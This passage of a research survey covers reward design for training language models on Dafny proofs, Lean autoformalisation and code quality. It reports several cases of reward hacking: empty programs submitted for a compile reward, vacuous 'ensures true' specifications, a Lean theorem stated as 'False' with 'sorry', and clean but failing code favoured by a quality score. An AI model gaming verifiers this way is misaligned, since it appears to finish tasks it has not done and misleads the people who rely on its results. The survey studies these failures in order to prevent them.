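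Filtering also made the reward sparser. If a model passes 0.3% of its attempts, at most about 2.4% of groups of eight attempts contain a verified program. Tan therefore gave a 30-billion-parameter model up to four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of filtered tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Nearly all the successes came on the first attempt. In about half of the training episodes where the first attempt failed, the model later submitted empty or nearly empty code. An empty program that compiled earned a reward of 0.1, the same as a serious attempt that Dafny couldn't verify.

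*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applied a similar filter to repair tasks for coding agents, using a judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. It reports consistent gains from training on the remaining tasks.

### Testing the specification

Sometimes the program already exists and the model has to write its specification. The weakest possible specification is `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. *Re:Form* (2025) found that its model exploited the verification reward by writing such weak specifications. It added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification, which Dafny can check by proving that the model's specification implies the reference.

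That reward stops helping once the model matches a weak reference. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a search function whose reference specification constrained the result only when the function reported a match. The specification allowed six of the eight wrong results they tried.

Their alternative is to test whether a specification rejects wrong outputs. They run the program on an input, record the true output and have a language model propose false ones. For a program that returns the largest element, or −1 for an empty array, they use these tests:

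| Input | True output | False output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the array. A specification earns 0.5 in total for being readable, compiling and verifying, plus 0.5 times the share of false outputs it rejects. The weak one rejects a quarter of them and earns 0.625, while the stronger one rejects three quarters and earns 0.875.

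Under these rules alone, the vacuous specification `ensures true` would receive a reward of at least 0.5, while a meaningful specification that compiled but failed verification would receive 0.2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore give vacuous specifications a reward of zero.

They tested each part of the reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the full reward, the model's specifications rejected 22.2% of false outputs, and 4.4% of its programs verified. Without the false-output tests, the rejection rate was 19.1%. Without the verification reward, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the share of programs that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject many false outputs by rejecting true ones as well, so the tests are useful only alongside the proof.

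The tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in model calls, and training can reuse them. But they compare a specification with the existing program, not with what its developer intended, so if the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly gets a full score.

### Mathematics translated into Lean

Lean is a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. To prove an ordinary mathematical problem in Lean, someone must first translate its statement into Lean's language, a task known as autoformalisation. The kernel does not check that the translation means the same as the original, as *SemantEq* (2026) points out. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

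*SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) gives an example from the Putnam competition. The problem asks for a proof that a set $S$ of rational numbers is the set of positive rationals, given that $S$ is closed under addition and multiplication and that for every rational $r$, exactly one of three things holds: $r$ is in $S$, $-r$ is in $S$, or $r=0$. A model's translation compiled, but it required only that at least one of the three holds. The set of all rationals also meets that condition, so the translated theorem is false.

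In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 only if a translation compiles and a language model finds it consistent with the original problem. They also trained with each check alone, and they report results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

| Reward | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency judge alone | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
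| Both required | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

The reward needed both the compiler and the judge. With only the compiler, the model learned to write the same irrelevant statement for every problem. In the paper's example, the theorem is just `False`, followed by `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. With only the judge, the model copied sentences from the problem, which kept the meaning but were not Lean code.

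The judge is much less exact than the compiler. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied most of the training verdicts, accepted 77% of correct ProofNet translations and about 6% of deliberately altered ones. To look for reward hacking, Huang, Jin and colleagues had compiled translations reviewed by hand. Reviewers accepted 38.8% of the trained model's translations, compared with 50.4% for the judge used in evaluation. For an older system, the rates were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's rate was about 12 points higher than the reviewers' in both cases, so training doesn't seem to have exploited it. But this judge was a different model from DeepSeek-V3, so the trained model's higher acceptance rate among human reviewers is better evidence of real improvement than the similar gaps between judge and reviewers.

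Su and colleagues still require each translation to compile, but their judge, Gemini Flash 3, compares it with a reference and gives a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The Putnam translation above scored 0.5. In the table, a translation counts as faithful if it scores at least 0.7. The table compares Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further training with GRPO on new problems.

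| Benchmark and training | Compiles | Compiles and is faithful | Faithful share of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao-Formal, fine-tuned | 61.8% | 41.0% | 66% |
| Gaokao-Formal, with GRPO | 77.6% | 51.4% | 66% |
| PutnamBench, fine-tuned | 28.5% | 14.3% | 50% |
| PutnamBench, with GRPO | 47.9% | 23.6% | 49% |

GRPO produced more faithful translations, but only because more translations compiled. The share of compiled translations that were faithful, calculated in the last column from the other two, barely changes. The newly compiled problems may be harder, which would hide some improvement in faithfulness. There was no run that used the compiler alone, so it is also unclear how far the share would have fallen without the judge.

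A judge's errors limit the whole system even when Lean proves the translated statement. In *JURY-RL* (2026), 87.7% of the translations that the consistency checker accepted were correct. *CriticLean* (2025) tries to improve the judge by training it with reinforcement learning to assess whether a Lean statement matches the original.

Part of the semantic check can also be made formal. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) generates related statements from the original problem, predicts how each should relate logically to a correct translation, and uses Lean to test those relations. When the results were used to guide a translation model, the rate of translations that had drifted from the original meaning fell by 47%. A language model still writes and translates the related statements, so its mistakes can affect the check.

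### Quality scores for code that passes its tests

Most code has no formal specification, so training usually relies on tests. Passing code can still be hard to read, slow or insecure. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, added a quality score from programs that look for faults such as unused code and unsafe handling of data. If $W$ is the weighted number of faults, the reward is

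$$0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{tests}}+0.5\,\frac{1}{1+W}.$$

They compared models trained with and without the quality score on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality without, then with | Test score without, then with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766, then 0.878 | 0.567, then 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859, then 0.894 | 0.601, then 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791, then 0.864 | 0.305, then 0.217 |

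In 159 blind comparisons, people preferred the quality-trained Qwen's code 78.6% of the time, so the gain wasn't limited to the automatic score. But OLMo's test score fell by more than a quarter, so the paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer doesn't hold for that model.

The weights may explain that fall. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no detected faults earns 0.7, while one that passes every test but has a single medium fault, with a weight of 2.5, earns 0.64. A weak model that rarely passes the tests can therefore gain more by writing clean code that doesn't work. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that, where possible, only code that runs correctly should receive preference rewards, which would prevent this.

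Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, let quality affect only the solutions that pass. A grading model inspects all the solutions to a task, can run its own checks, and ranks those that passed by criteria such as precision and unnecessary changes. Each passing solution $i$ gets a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

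$$A_i^\star=(1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f},$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of solutions that pass and $\bar f$ is the average factor among them. If two of four solutions pass, with factors of 1 and 0.25, their advantages change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The failed solutions stay at −0.5.

Dividing by $\bar f$ keeps the total positive advantage the same. Without that step, the two advantages would be 0.5 and 0.125, and penalties would outweigh rewards across the group. When Dong and colleagues left it out, answers quickly grew longer and test results became unstable. In a controlled comparison using a 310-billion-parameter model, the full method gave higher pass rates late in training on one software benchmark and used fewer tokens on both benchmarks. Grading took about 600 seconds per group, even with a model trained for the job.

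Under this rule, a passing solution never gets a negative advantage, and if only one solution passes, it keeps its full reward. The rule is reasonable when the tests cover most of the task. If the test were a word counter, the rule would still reinforce "Scattering.", though less than a better valid answer. Dong and colleagues handle proven cheating separately by setting its reward to zero.

A smaller experiment in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also found no loss of correctness. Adding a score for verification quality to a correctness reward raised the share of issues solved on the first attempt from 39.6% to 40.7%, a gain of about three issues out of 270. A version that assigned the credit to individual tokens reached 43.0%.

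The wider literature is less reassuring. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code, most of them not limited to reinforcement learning. Correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of the reported quality gains, and was not reported in nearly three in ten. Some policies trained on a single automatic quality score learned to write trivial code. In Kadam's own tests, training-time methods clearly beat choosing the best of several samples only on fault counts from the methods' own analysers. The blind human comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison is therefore especially valuable, although it covered only one model.

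### Better tests or another reward

Some apparent quality problems are gaps or errors in the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark. Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. A quality score given only to passing code could not have rewarded the correct fixes that the tests rejected.

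*Option-GRPO* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the effect of a better verifier with that of an added quality term. The model trained with its full reward solved 61.4% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 34.2% for a pass-or-fail reward. The full reward added quality and consistency terms, but it also gave partial credit for how well the code ran. A simpler training method that used only this graded execution reward reached 52.7%, so the quality terms probably account for much less than the whole difference.

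A verifier can also include speed, because a program can measure it. In *RLPF* (2026), the share of correct programs that were no faster than the baseline was 36.6% when the model was trained on tests alone and 15.0% when performance was part of the reward. When *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added raw running time to the reward, performance on a stricter speed standard rose by at most 5%, while plain correctness fell by a relative 8%. Ordinary test rewards with better training data, including new tests for both correctness and speed, remained the strongest baseline.

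Readability and unnecessary changes are harder to express as tests, so they still need a quality score or a judge. The same is true of almost the entire request in constraint-following tasks.
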